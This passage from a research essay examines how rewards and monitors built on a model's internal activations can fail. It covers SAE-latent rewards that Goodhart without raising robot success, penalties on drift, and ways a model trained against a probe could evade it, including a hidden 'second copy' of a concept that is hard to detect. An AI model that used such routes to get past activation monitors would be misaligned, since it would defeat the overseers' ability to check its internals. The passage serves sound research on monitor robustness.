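A readout can also stop tracking its concept without any training. In *When Internal Feedback Goodharts*, researchers computed a reward from sparse autoencoder latents in Octo-Base, a model that controls robots. The latents tracked the task and its phases, and in a small pilot they were associated with success. The researchers then had the model propose several short sequences of actions and chose those with the highest reward. The chosen sequences had a far higher reward than randomly chosen ones, but the robot did not succeed more often.

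It probably helps to combine the readout with a reward for the real outcome. The forum post *Mechanistic interpretability as reward signal for RL* describes rewarding Qwen3.5-4B for the activity of selected latents at each token as well as for correct answers. The model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 64% to 83%. When the same latents were rewarded only once per answer, accuracy reached 76%. In this setup, the model would have lost some of its reward for correct answers if a latent had stopped tracking good reasoning, though the experiment covers only one small model and one kind of problem.

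A reward may not create a second copy if the network already represents the concept well. If a task needs truth, for example, a good existing representation leaves little error for a new one to reduce, as in the two-route calculation. Goodfire's results fit this, since the probes kept working on a model that had learned to use the information more.

Penalties for drift also make a copy less likely, but how much depends on what they measure. Developers often penalise the KL divergence between the trained model's predictions and the original's. This limits changes in the text but not changes in activations that leave the text the same, so it wouldn't prevent a spare direction from taking over the readout.

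A penalty on the movement of the activations themselves is better suited to that. If any movement in the angle calculation has a stiffness of 10 instead of 1, the total penalty for raising the readout increases from 1.9 to 15.7 at 30°, but only from 50.5 to 55 at 0°. The added stiffness therefore mostly discourages ways of raising the readout that previously had a small penalty.

In experiments that train a model against a monitor of its own activations, some monitors still work afterwards and others fail. When a monitor fails, a loose readout is usually a simpler explanation than a second copy, because it requires no new computation of the concept. A second copy is more plausible if the reward checks the readout against labels, another part of training favours a distorted version of the concept, and these two pressures apply to inputs that the network can easily tell apart. None of the experiments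 above combined these conditions.

Researchers could distinguish the outcomes by fitting a new probe after training and comparing it with the original one. If both probes fail and the model's verdicts are worse, the shared concept has probably shifted. If only the original probe fails, the model still represents the concept, but either the readout has separated from it or the whole representation has rotated. A second copy would be the hardest to notice, because both probes and the verdicts could remain accurate. Detecting it would require running the swaps described earlier before and after training.
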